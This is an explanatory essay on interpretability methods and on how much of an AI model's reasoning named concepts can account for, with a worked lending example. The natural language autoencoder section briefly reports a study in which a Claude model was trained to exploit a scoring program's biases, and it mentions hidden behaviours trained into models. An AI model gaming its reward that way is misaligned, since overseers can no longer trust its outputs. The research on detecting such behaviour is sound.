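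The graph's other weakness is that the substitute may reach the same output as the original model by different steps. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed the strength of individual features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

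### Why a labelled feature is not yet a concept

A labeled feature may not match the concept its label names. The label usually comes from a person or a language model that looks at the texts where the feature is most active, but the feature may also respond more weakly to many texts that the label doesn't describe. The automatic descriptions of Stammer and colleagues' text patterns had the same weakness.

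Some features, such as the one labelled "say DAG" in the acronym graph, promote a particular output and don't describe the input. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, the label "say refused" might accurately describe a step in the computation, but it wouldn't give a reason for the refusal.

The number of features is another obstacle. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders have about a hundred active features per token, so a 40-token prompt has about 4,000. Their pruning method typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers merge similar features into groups to make a diagram people can follow. An explanation short enough to read therefore leaves something out, even if every feature has a perfect name.

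### Starting from the model's own words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* avoids the labelling step by using the model's own tokens as the vocabulary. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the work, which the company's researchers carried out on its own Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

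J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t denotes the activations at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ denotes the last layer's activations for the same token or a later one. J_ℓ is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change in the activations at layer ℓ on the final activations. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each token gives one direction per token. The more the activations at layer ℓ point in the direction for "spider", the more likely the model is, on average, to output "spider" now or later.

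There are more tokens than activation dimensions, so enough token directions could rebuild almost any activations, just as enough random concepts can produce a high completeness score. The analysis therefore uses only a few token directions at a time and compares them with the same number of random ones. In the middle layers, about 25 tokens are typically active above the random level. The variance they explain beyond what the random directions explain is never more than 10%.

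This small share can still have a large effect. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but the direction for "spider" is active in the middle of the model. Swapping it for the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

They then compared the part of a concept's representation that these directions capture with the rest of it. In one experiment, the model had to name an item from a category, such as a sport. In the other, it had to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider.

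| Task | Part swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | Captured by token directions | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Naming an item | The rest | About 93% | 5% |
| Two-step questions | Captured by token directions | Roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Two-step questions | The rest | Roughly 85–90% | 28% |

A swap counted as successful in the naming task if it put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs, and in the two-step task if it made the new answer the most likely output. On the two-step questions, the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the token directions at their original values, so most of the remaining effect seems to pass through those directions too. In these tasks, the share of variance greatly understates how much of the computation can be put into words.

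In other tasks, the words make little difference. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the direction for the language's name with that of another language, for example "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language of the Spanish passage, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was active about equally often in all these cases, so someone who only read the active words would have wrongly concluded that it explained the continuation.

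Sometimes a concept becomes active as a word in the model only when the model is asked about it. For example, the model can break lines of text at roughly the right width without any number words being active. When the model is asked how many characters are in the line, number words become active, and swapping them changes its answer.

The researchers also removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or the classification of text as positive or negative. A loan decision might be more like classifying a review than answering a two-step question. If so, the words active in a lender's model could be plausible reasons for its decision without contributing much to it. Swapping those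 words for others could test this.

The 10% figure also depends on the method. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, so "missed payment" would not have its own direction. In some layers, the model's next block amplified certain sparse-autoencoder features more than it amplified the token directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of what they were looking for. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but a result on another model can't confirm the percentages for Claude.

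### Turning activations into text and back

Several sentences can carry more information than 25 separate words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in up to about 500 tokens of text, and another copy to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the second copy is needed because nobody knows what the activations encode. Researchers therefore can't check the description directly, but they can measure how close the rebuilt activations are to the originals.

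Both copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, describes the same method on Qwen, an open model, with 20,000 training documents instead of 100,000.

| Vocabulary | Model | Variance explained | Who measured it |
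|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 single tokens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10%, beyond random directions | Anthropic |
| Text, after learning from summaries only | Typical value across models | 30–40% | Anthropic |
| Text, after reinforcement learning | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 60–80% | Anthropic |
| Text, after reinforcement learning | Gemma-3-27B | 71% (38% before) | Anthropic |
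| Text, after reinforcement learning | Qwen | 70% | *How robust are natural language autoencoders* |

These figures are all shares of variance in activations, but they range from below 10% to 80%, mainly because the methods in the later rows allow far more words and use a whole language model to interpret them.

The 60–80% measures how much of the activations a second copy of the model can rebuild from the descriptions, not how much a person would understand from them. If a lender's model came with a description that copied the applicant's file, the second copy could rebuild the activations perfectly, but the applicant would learn nothing about the decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted the input word for word, but this partial copying did not dominate, and full copying was impossible because the inputs were longer than the descriptions could be.

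A high score doesn't require readable text either. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The summaries prevented this, but the researchers made them by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking" about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of the descriptions' plausible style must also come from it.

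Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points and translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code. Shortening the text to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions reduced the variance explained substantially, though a lay person would probably want a short, consistent explanation.

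The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't reduce their number. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true claim reduced the reconstruction's accuracy more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

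A reader does not necessarily learn much more from a better reconstruction. When descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were used to help classify texts, accuracy rose only from 83% to 86% over the course of reinforcement learning. Opus 4.6 also had a lower share of variance explained than the two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in ways that make this comparison uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to treat variance explained as a measure of understanding.

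Editing the descriptions can change what the model does, which is evidence that they capture information the model uses. In one experiment, the model was completing a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words too. They then rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time.

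Free text can also express ideas that are missing from a dictionary of features, which can only contain patterns that are common enough in its training data. Researchers trained one Claude model to exploit the known biases of the program that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting a scorer's biases. The text descriptions did mention that idea, although their training text didn't include it.

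Part of the missing 20–40% of variance may be due to limited training, because the share explained was still growing with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The limit on description length probably accounts for some of it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that the model may be unable to express some information in language, such as the cue that triggers a hidden behaviour trained into it. They call this concern speculative, and the reconstruction score doesn't distinguish information that can't be put into words from information the describing model left out.

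### Language models with a layer of named concepts

Guide Labs, an AI company, builds the concepts into the model instead of looking for them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. It is a bottleneck model with a side channel, on a much larger scale than the bird and animal classifiers. The score for a possible next token y is the sum of three terms:

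score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The k term comes from known concepts, the u term from concepts the model discovered in training, and the ε term from a residual that neither covers. W_y is a fixed list of weights for the token y. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model has about 33,000 known concepts and about 100,000 discovered ones. Each concept adds a definite amount to each token's score, so the company can say exactly how much each one contributed.

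Guide Labs measures how much of the output depends on the concepts with a score called concept contribution:

(|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The concept contribution counts discovered concepts as well as known ones. If the known concepts contribute 2 points to a token's score, the discovered ones 7 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 90%, but the known concepts, which had names before training, supply only 20%. Measuring only that share would require leaving the discovered concepts' part, u, out of the numerator. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company names a discovered concept after training, from the tokens it promotes most strongly. These names have the same weakness as automatic labels for features.

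According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, an automated system labelled chunks of the training text for known concepts, and the labels record only the presence of a concept. So the model learns, for example, which passages contain an apology but not which words express it, and a missing label doesn't mean that the concept is absent. Guide Labs also uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name. This rating checks the concept's effect on the output but not whether the concept was in the text.

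Guide Labs reports that the concept layer adds a small overhead that stays the same regardless of model size, and that the concept contribution rises as training uses more computing power. It also says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These are the developer's own measurements, but if they hold up, a concept layer need not make a language model much worse.

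The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. The billions of parameters before the concept layer determine how active each concept is, and the sum doesn't explain how. A lender with such a model could tell an applicant that "unstable income" had lowered her score by a certain amount, but not what in her application had made that concept active. Guide Labs has a separate method for estimating which input tokens affected an output most, but it doesn't explain why those tokens had that effect.

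## What the remaining gap consists of, and how naming new concepts narrows it

Several unrelated shortcomings can add to a gap such as the lender's 7 points. Some lie in the list of concepts, some in the researcher's predictor or data, and some in the model itself. Researchers usually tell them apart by changing one thing, keeping the model fixed, and measuring again.

### Taking the lender's gap apart

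The researcher in the loan example had twelve named variables and a predictor that was right about 78% of applicants, against 85% for the model and 50% for guessing. Suppose her predictor was a weighted sum, which gives a missed payment the same weight for every applicant. The model may give it much more weight when the applicant has an irregular income than when they have a steady salary. She can test for this by switching to a predictor that can combine variables, such as a collection of decision trees. If accuracy on fresh applicants rises to 80%, then 2 points of the 7-point gap came from the way she combined the variables she already had. If accuracy doesn't rise, she has learned less, because a flexible predictor needs more training cases than a simple one and may not have had enough.

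A concept on the list can also have poor values. A file may record income only as "high" or "low", or a clerk may have ticked "steady income" after glancing at one payslip. To check for this, the researcher can ask two loan officers to read the same 200 files separately and count how often they disagree, then replace the doubtful entries and refit. In the example, using income in dollars and a corrected "steady income" column raises the figure to 81%. The new values have to come from the file or from people, because values taken from the model's own activations could produce the same rise through leakage.

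To look for concepts missing from the list, she starts with the applicants on whom the model and her predictor disagree, since the model must be using something else there. Many of their bank statements show the balance falling almost to zero in the days before payday. She calls this "runs out before payday", checks every applicant's statements for it and adds it as a thirteenth variable, which brings accuracy to 83%. Tan and colleagues' test for missing variables can suggest that a list is too short, but not what to add.

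| What the researcher has done | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve variables, weighted sum | 78% | 7 points | 7/35 = 20% |
| Allowed the variables to interact | 80% | 5 points | 5/35 = 14% |
| Measured two of them better | 81% | 4 points | 4/35 = 11% |
| Named one new variable | 83% | 2 points | 2/35 = 6% |

The lender's model is the same in every row, and so are its decisions. The unexplained share still falls by more than two thirds.

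The 2 points that the table credits to interactions and the 2 it credits to the new variable depend on the order of the steps. If the researcher had added "runs out before payday" first, it might have lifted the weighted sum from 78% to 82% and left less for the other two steps. ConceptSHAP addresses this problem by averaging over every order. The small gains may also be luck. The rise from 80% to 81% is a difference of 10 people among 1,000. If the two predictors disagree about 50 people and the newer one is right on 30 of them, chance alone would do at least that well about one time in ten. A researcher who tries many improvements on the same test applicants will eventually find one that helps only on those applicants, so the final figure should come from a new set of applicants.

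Part of the remaining two-point gap may come from a shortage of training data. The researcher can check by training the same kind of predictor on the same applicants but giving it everything in the file, including information available to the model that she has no name for. If it reaches only 84%, no set of named concepts would have reached 85% with that data and technique, so only 1 point can be attributed to the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues set a ceiling for their scene classifier in much the same way. Testing on a different population can cause a similar loss. A predictor fitted to last year's applicants may do badly on this year's because the economy changed, and refitting it on this year's data would show whether that is the reason.

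The last point could come from a shortcut. Perhaps applications from one broker arrive on an older form, and that broker's clients default more often. The model's advantage would then disappear on applications from a region where the broker doesn't operate. This shortcut can be named ("came through this broker"), so it counts as a missing concept in the arithmetic, even though few lenders would want to cite it in a refusal notice.

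The model's plain mistakes lower its accuracy, which narrows the accuracy gap, but they also reduce agreement, because a predictor has to copy them to match the model. If the errors of the original model and the predictor overlap only as often as expected by chance, the two disagree about 304 applicants, and the predictor is right about 117 of them. The model is wrong in those 117 cases, so they aren't evidence that it has insight beyond the twelve variables. Comparing the disagreements with what the borrowers actually did shows which cases these are.

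Any gap that remains after these tests might come from a pattern nobody has a word for. There is no direct test for this, and a researcher who concludes it by elimination may have done one of the other tests badly. But researchers can learn something by showing people examples with feedback, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with mug shots. If people learn to sort new cases correctly but can't say how, they have picked up a concept that lacks a name. If they can't learn to sort them, people may be unable to perceive the pattern, or the examples may have nothing in common.

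### Sentences proposed by a sparse autoencoder

Finding "runs out before payday" took a person with an eye for bank statements. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, automate the search for collections of text. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for properties of the texts that predict some outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline, and writes each one as a short sentence. It has three steps:

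1. An existing network turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. A sparse autoencoder trained on these lists supplies the features. It doesn't receive the outcome at this stage.
2. A regression with a penalty on its weights picks the 20 features that best predict the outcome together.
3. The language model GPT-4o reads ten texts where a feature is strongly active and ten where it is weakly active, and proposes a sentence that distinguishes them. It does this three times per feature, and the method keeps the sentence that fits best.

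A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads texts not used in the first three steps and marks whether each sentence is true of each text. The final predictor receives only those yes-or-no answers, so it can't use anything in the feature that the sentence leaves out, except what the labelling model reads into the sentence.

The reason this can work is a bound on how much predictive power a feature loses when a sentence replaces it. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active and Ẑ be 1 when the sentence is true of the text. Let Y be an outcome between 0 and 1. The separation S(Z) is the difference in average outcome between texts with the feature and texts without it, ignoring the sign, and S(Ẑ) is the same for the sentence. Then

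|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P[Ẑ = 0], P[Z = 0])

Precision is how often the feature is active when the sentence is true, and recall is how often the sentence is true when the feature is active. Suppose a lender runs the method on loan officers' written notes. One feature is active in 10% of them, and 45% of those applicants default, compared with 15% of the others, so the separation is 0.30. If the sentence "mentions borrowing from relatives" has precision and recall of 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11, and the sentence must have a separation of at least 0.19. With precision and recall of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.33 and the bound guarantees nothing. In practice the bound is often too loose to be useful, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. For the headlines, all but one of the significant sentences had a separation of 0.16 or less.

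The researchers first tried the method on a problem whose answer they knew. They marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested whether the method could recover the topics. It found two exactly, and its sentences for the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad. One, for example, covered highways in New York State when the actual topic was roads across the north-eastern US.

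They then used three real collections. The first had pairs of headlines for the same article, and the task was to tell which had drawn more clicks. The second had restaurant reviews with star ratings, and the third had speeches from the US Congress, labelled by party. Of 60 sentences, 45 were still significant predictors on new texts when all the sentences for a task were in one regression, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. Headlines with a question for the reader got fewer clicks, and those that mentioned surprise or shock got more.

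These sentences also improved predictions based on concepts researchers had already named. An older study of Congress had listed 300 phrases that mark one party or the other. Counts of those phrases gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 new sentences raised it to 0.74, more than doubling the margin over chance. For headlines, five properties from an earlier study gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding 15 new sentences raised it to 0.70.

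#### How much of the predictive power the sentences keep

Here the "black box" is a simple predictor trained directly on the 1,536-number embeddings. An appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* traces where accuracy drops between that predictor and the final sentences. The drops occur at different points in the three collections.

| Collection | Score with 20 sentences | Main loss | Probable cause |
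|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | AUC 0.69 | 0.08, when the autoencoder's features replace the embeddings | Too few headlines (about 14,000) to learn good features |
| Restaurant reviews | R² 0.76 | 0.06, when sentences replace the 20 features | Imperfect sentences, labelling errors, or yes-or-no answers that are too coarse |
| Congress speeches | AUC 0.70 | When 20 features replace all 4,096 | Too short a list |

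This applies the lender's decomposition to real data and identifies three of the same components. The paper does not give a single figure for the share recovered, but the share can be estimated from its numbers. For headlines, the embeddings had an AUC of about 0.77 if nothing was lost after the first step, so the sentences recover about 70% (0.19 / 0.27) of the above-chance AUC. Any later loss would lower that share. For restaurant reviews, the sentences keep about 93% of the R² of the 20 features they describe (0.76 out of 0.82). For Congress, putting the features into words caused no measurable loss.

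However, the ceiling is modest because it comes from a simple predictor on existing embeddings. A network trained on the full texts might predict better, and all three shares would then be lower.

In a test on the restaurant reviews, the size of the gap depended on how the features were described. For each of the 20 features, the researchers generated ten candidate sentences and kept the best-fitting and the worst-fitting. Together, the 20 best sentences had an R² of 0.76, and the 20 worst had 0.61. One feature's best sentence, about disputes over billing or refunds, accounted for 10% of the variation in ratings. Its worst, about the restaurant trying to respond to a problem, accounted for 0.3%. A researcher with only the worst sentences would have reported a much larger gap and might have attributed it to the limits of language. Movva and colleagues note that a feature may have no faithful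 description, or it may have one that the search missed. When a sentence fits badly, their measurements can't show which is the case.

A sentence can also predict well without explaining anything. On restaurant reviews, the rival method HypoGeniC had a slightly higher R² (0.78), partly because it used sentences such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. Similarly, a lender could close its gap by having a language model read the file and adding its judgment as the variable "seems unlikely to repay", but the applicant would learn nothing from it.

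Movva and colleagues predict the real outcome, so their figures don't show which sentences a particular loan model relies on, although the method could predict a model's outputs instead. A search through 4,096 features will also turn up about 200 that pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance, so the researchers test only 20 sentences, on new texts and with a threshold of 0.25%. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that searching through many hypotheses requires statistical tests designed for large numbers of them.

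Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results in other uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is compatible with the successes above, because the method may be worse than alternatives at acting on known concepts but is especially good at finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Of these two uses, only finding new concepts narrows the gap.

### Chess concepts without names

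In the text experiments, a language model could describe the features in English because they came from text. Chess is a harder case. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Some of what it learned matches concepts that people already have names for. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from its activations.

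Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, with the aim of teaching them to people. Nobody could supply labelled examples of such concepts in advance, so the researchers derived them from AlphaZero's own choices. AlphaZero explores many lines of play when it considers a position. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred with those along inferior lines, and searched for a sparse direction (a list of numbers, mostly zeros) along which the preferred line's activations scored higher. Each direction was a candidate concept.

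Two filters removed most of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier, weaker version of the network that did not choose AlphaZero's moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it then chose the right moves in others. The second tested novelty by checking whether AlphaZero's own games provided better material than human games for rebuilding the concept's direction. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023 preprint) reports that the teachability filter removed 97.6% of candidates and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, which leaves about 17 of every 1,000.

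The 97.6% is not an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught. Some candidates were probably not concepts at all, since a search can always find a direction that fits the few positions it was given. The filter also used a neural network as the student, and a network may learn things from examples that a person can't, or fail to learn things a person can.

The final test therefore had to involve people. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, attempted puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points according to the preprint. Each player was given 36 to 48 puzzles.

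The study used few puzzles. If they were split evenly across the three stages, the 6-point improvement is one extra puzzle out of 16, and the 42-point improvement is five out of 12. For a player who solves about half the puzzles, luck alone typically moves the difference between two sets of 12 by about 20 points, so only the largest of the four gains clearly stands out on its own. It is a little more persuasive that all four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse. The players may also have got used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays, without learning any particular concept. Giving comparable players random AlphaZero positions and testing them on the same puzzles would help to separate the two explanations. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which seems right to me.

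The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without needing names for them. In terms of the lender example, a person can close part of the gap without adding a word to the vocabulary. But these grandmasters are among the best chess players in the world, and the filters selected the most teachable concepts. An ordinary club player shown the same positions might learn nothing.

### New words for machine concepts

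If people can learn a machine's concept before it has a name, the obvious next step is to name it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, on the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently, so even a concept they seem to share will differ on inspection. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. This is a useful precaution against labels that overstate what they describe, like those on the film-review concepts and language-model features.

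Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that new words are unnecessary because longer descriptions in existing words can replace them. They agree that existing language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps at great length, but they argue that length matters. Someone who had to describe a house every time would find it hard to talk about courthouses and houseboats. A good new word also can't be so precise that it rarely applies or so broad that it carries no information.

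If Hewitt and colleagues are right, a "pattern for which no one has a word" can be described in existing words, but the description is too long to be practical. Coining a word would then add the pattern to the vocabulary without changing what language can express. But the word only helps people who have learned what it means. A borrower understands "runs out before payday" without explanation, whereas a made-up word for a pattern across forty bank entries would need a definition at least as long as the description it replaced.

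Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, later tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open language model. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary and kept everything else fixed. They then trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, using questions that ended with a request for that kind of answer and replies that had the property in question, such as being a single sentence long. Afterwards they asked the model to describe the new word in English. To check the description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the change in behaviour it reproduced:

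(score with the word or description − score of the unchanged model) / (score of the training replies − score of the unchanged model)

This has the same form as the completeness score, with the unchanged model as the baseline, and it can also exceed 100%.

| Property of the answers | New word | Model's own description | First synonym it offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
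| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Deliberately wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven properties tested | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The model's descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which supports the view that ordinary language can express most of these concepts in longer descriptions. Single words did much worse. The averages somewhat overstate how well the descriptions did, because scores above 100% offset the failures. If each score is capped at 100%, the descriptions average 78% and the new words 90%.

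In the row for "like", the model's description recovered only 32% of the effect, even though anyone could describe that property in five or six words. So a description may fall short because the describer missed something easy to say. The 20–40% of variance that natural language autoencoders left unexplained could also contain many things that someone else would have found words for.

One synonym Gemma offered for its single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. People wouldn't guess that "lack" means "be brief". A test in which one model writes the explanation and another uses it can therefore succeed with words that mean something else, or nothing, to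 a person. Human readers need to check the explanations before such scores count as a reduction in the gap.

The properties in the table are also human concepts that the researchers taught to the model, whereas in the lender's case a person has to learn concepts from the model. In another experiment, the researchers trained a word for something without an obvious human name, answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability, but only a model had to learn the word.

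### Whether the gap keeps shrinking

These results show that a model has no single fixed gap. In the loan example, the gap shrank by 5 points without any change to the model, and in the restaurant reviews, the choice of sentences changed R² by 0.15. A published gap is therefore an upper estimate of what people could not account for, unless leakage or a restated decision has inflated the concepts' score.

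The gap can also grow when the model changes. If the lender replaces its model with one that is right 88% of the time, the same thirteen variables at 83% leave 5 points of 38 unexplained, or 13%, up from 6%. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap to grow in general, because systems that exceed human ability will by definition do things people don't yet know how to do. This is their reply to the view that models will come to share human concepts as they get larger. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, which studies a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. If guessing is right half the time, the lower end of that range is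 no better than chance.

The decline may also occur because the deeper layers no longer need to store a concept once the network has used it to choose a move. Changing a concept in an early layer and checking whether the move changes would help to decide between the two explanations.

These experiments also don't show how large the nameless part is. Movva and colleagues separated the losses due to data, list length and wording, but had no test for features that can't be described. Schut and colleagues showed that some unnamed concepts can be taught, but didn't estimate what proportion of AlphaZero's play those concepts account for. Measuring the nameless part would require putting one model through the whole sequence of tests and then trying to teach people whatever was left.

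## Whether the gap measures what cannot be explained to a lay person

Nobody has yet put a model through that whole sequence, and the gap can't be assumed to supply the missing figure. The 20% of the model's judgment that the lender's twelve variables fail to recover is not necessarily the part that nobody could explain to a refused applicant, although Yeh and colleagues invite this reading when they suggest that the score can reveal what "may not be 'understandable' to humans".

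Suppose a list contains every word about a loan file that applicants understand, and someone has found the best possible predictor that uses only that list. If the lender's model responded only to things on the list, a predictor using the list could copy it, so the best one would be at least as accurate. If the model is more accurate, there must therefore be pairs of applicants whom the list describes identically but the model treats differently, approving one and refusing the other. Nobody can explain to the refused applicant, in those words, why she got a different answer.

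This argument is valid without any assumptions about how the model works inside, but it shows only that such pairs exist for one list of words. People who cite the gap usually want the list to stand for language in general and the 20% to apply to the person who got the refusal.

### Which words are on the list

The lender's unexplained share fell from 20% to 6% although the model did not change. So even without leakage, the score gives at most an upper limit on the accuracy that cannot be put into words, and with leakage it may not give even that. When a score is high but its concepts make no sense to people, the gap misses the part that is hard to explain, because that part is counted in the recovered accuracy.

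The twelve variables are also the lender's words, and applicants have fewer. Suppose four of them are terms such as "revolving utilisation" that most applicants don't know, and the best predictor the researcher can build from the other eight is right 74% of the time. The completeness score for the lay list is then

(74 − 50) / (85 − 50) = 24 / 35 = 69%

and the accuracy gap is 11 points instead of 7. The best predictor with all twelve variables can always ignore four of them, so if the lay list is part of the expert list, the lay gap is at least as large. (In a small sample the shorter list can still come out ahead by luck.)

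A sentence of explanation removes part of that difference. Revolving utilisation is the share of a credit-card limit that someone is using, which most borrowers would understand at once. If the balance and the limit are both on the lay list, a flexible predictor can divide one by the other and doesn't need the term. How much lay language leaves out therefore depends on how long the lay person will listen, which is close to what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say about long descriptions and new words.

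A patient can understand "bone spur" after one sentence about an outgrowth at the edge of a joint, but she can't find one on her own X-ray, so she has to trust somebody else that the reason is true. A borrower who is told she missed a payment knows whether that is true.

### One applicant

A completeness score averages over cases that can differ a great deal. Suppose 600 of the lender's 1,000 test applicants are clear cases and 400 are hard ones, and half of each group repaid.

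| Applicants | Model right | Twelve variables right | Accuracy gap | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 clear cases | 570 (95%) | 570 (95%) | 0 points | 100% |
| 400 hard cases | 280 (70%) | 210 (52.5%) | 17.5 points | 12.5% |
| All 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 780 (78%) | 7 points | 80% |

The named variables in this example recover everything for the first group and an eighth for the second, so nobody has a decision that is 80% explained. People in the second group are the most likely to dispute a refusal.

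The lender also has to know where the predictor and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree about 130 applicants, 65 of whom the model refuses and the predictor would approve. The twelve variables, taken together, favour a loan for these 65 people, so an account based on them can't explain the refusals. A single variable might still have played a part, such as a missed payment that a good income outweighed in the predictor. But a notice that listed the missed payment would leave out whatever else led the model to refuse.

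The lender can easily detect this problem by running both programs on every file. It can then pick out the 65 before any letter goes out and pass them to a loan officer. This makes case-by-case agreement more useful to the lender than a completeness score.

### Whether the model used the concept

Even when the two programs agree, the model may have responded to something other than the named concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier twice with a concept-only linear model like the one in *ELUDE*, changing only the collection of labelled pictures. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with another collection, Pascal. The Pascal list for a cornfield included "dog".

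The classifier was the same both times, so the difference comes from the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Another method, which names individual units of the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. One unit was "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. A lender that explained its model using branch applicants might well get different reasons than if it used online applicants, and neither set of reasons would be a safe guide to what the model does with a particular application.

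The researchers then asked whether a network could detect the concepts in such explanations well enough to be relying on them. They trained a linear model on an image network's activations to detect each concept, and measured its average precision, adjusted for how rare the concept is, where 100% is perfect. Bathrooms scored 43.3%. The five concepts that did most to explain "bathroom" were toilet (39.9%), shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door (9.6%), all harder to detect than the bathroom itself. Across the whole collection, the median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

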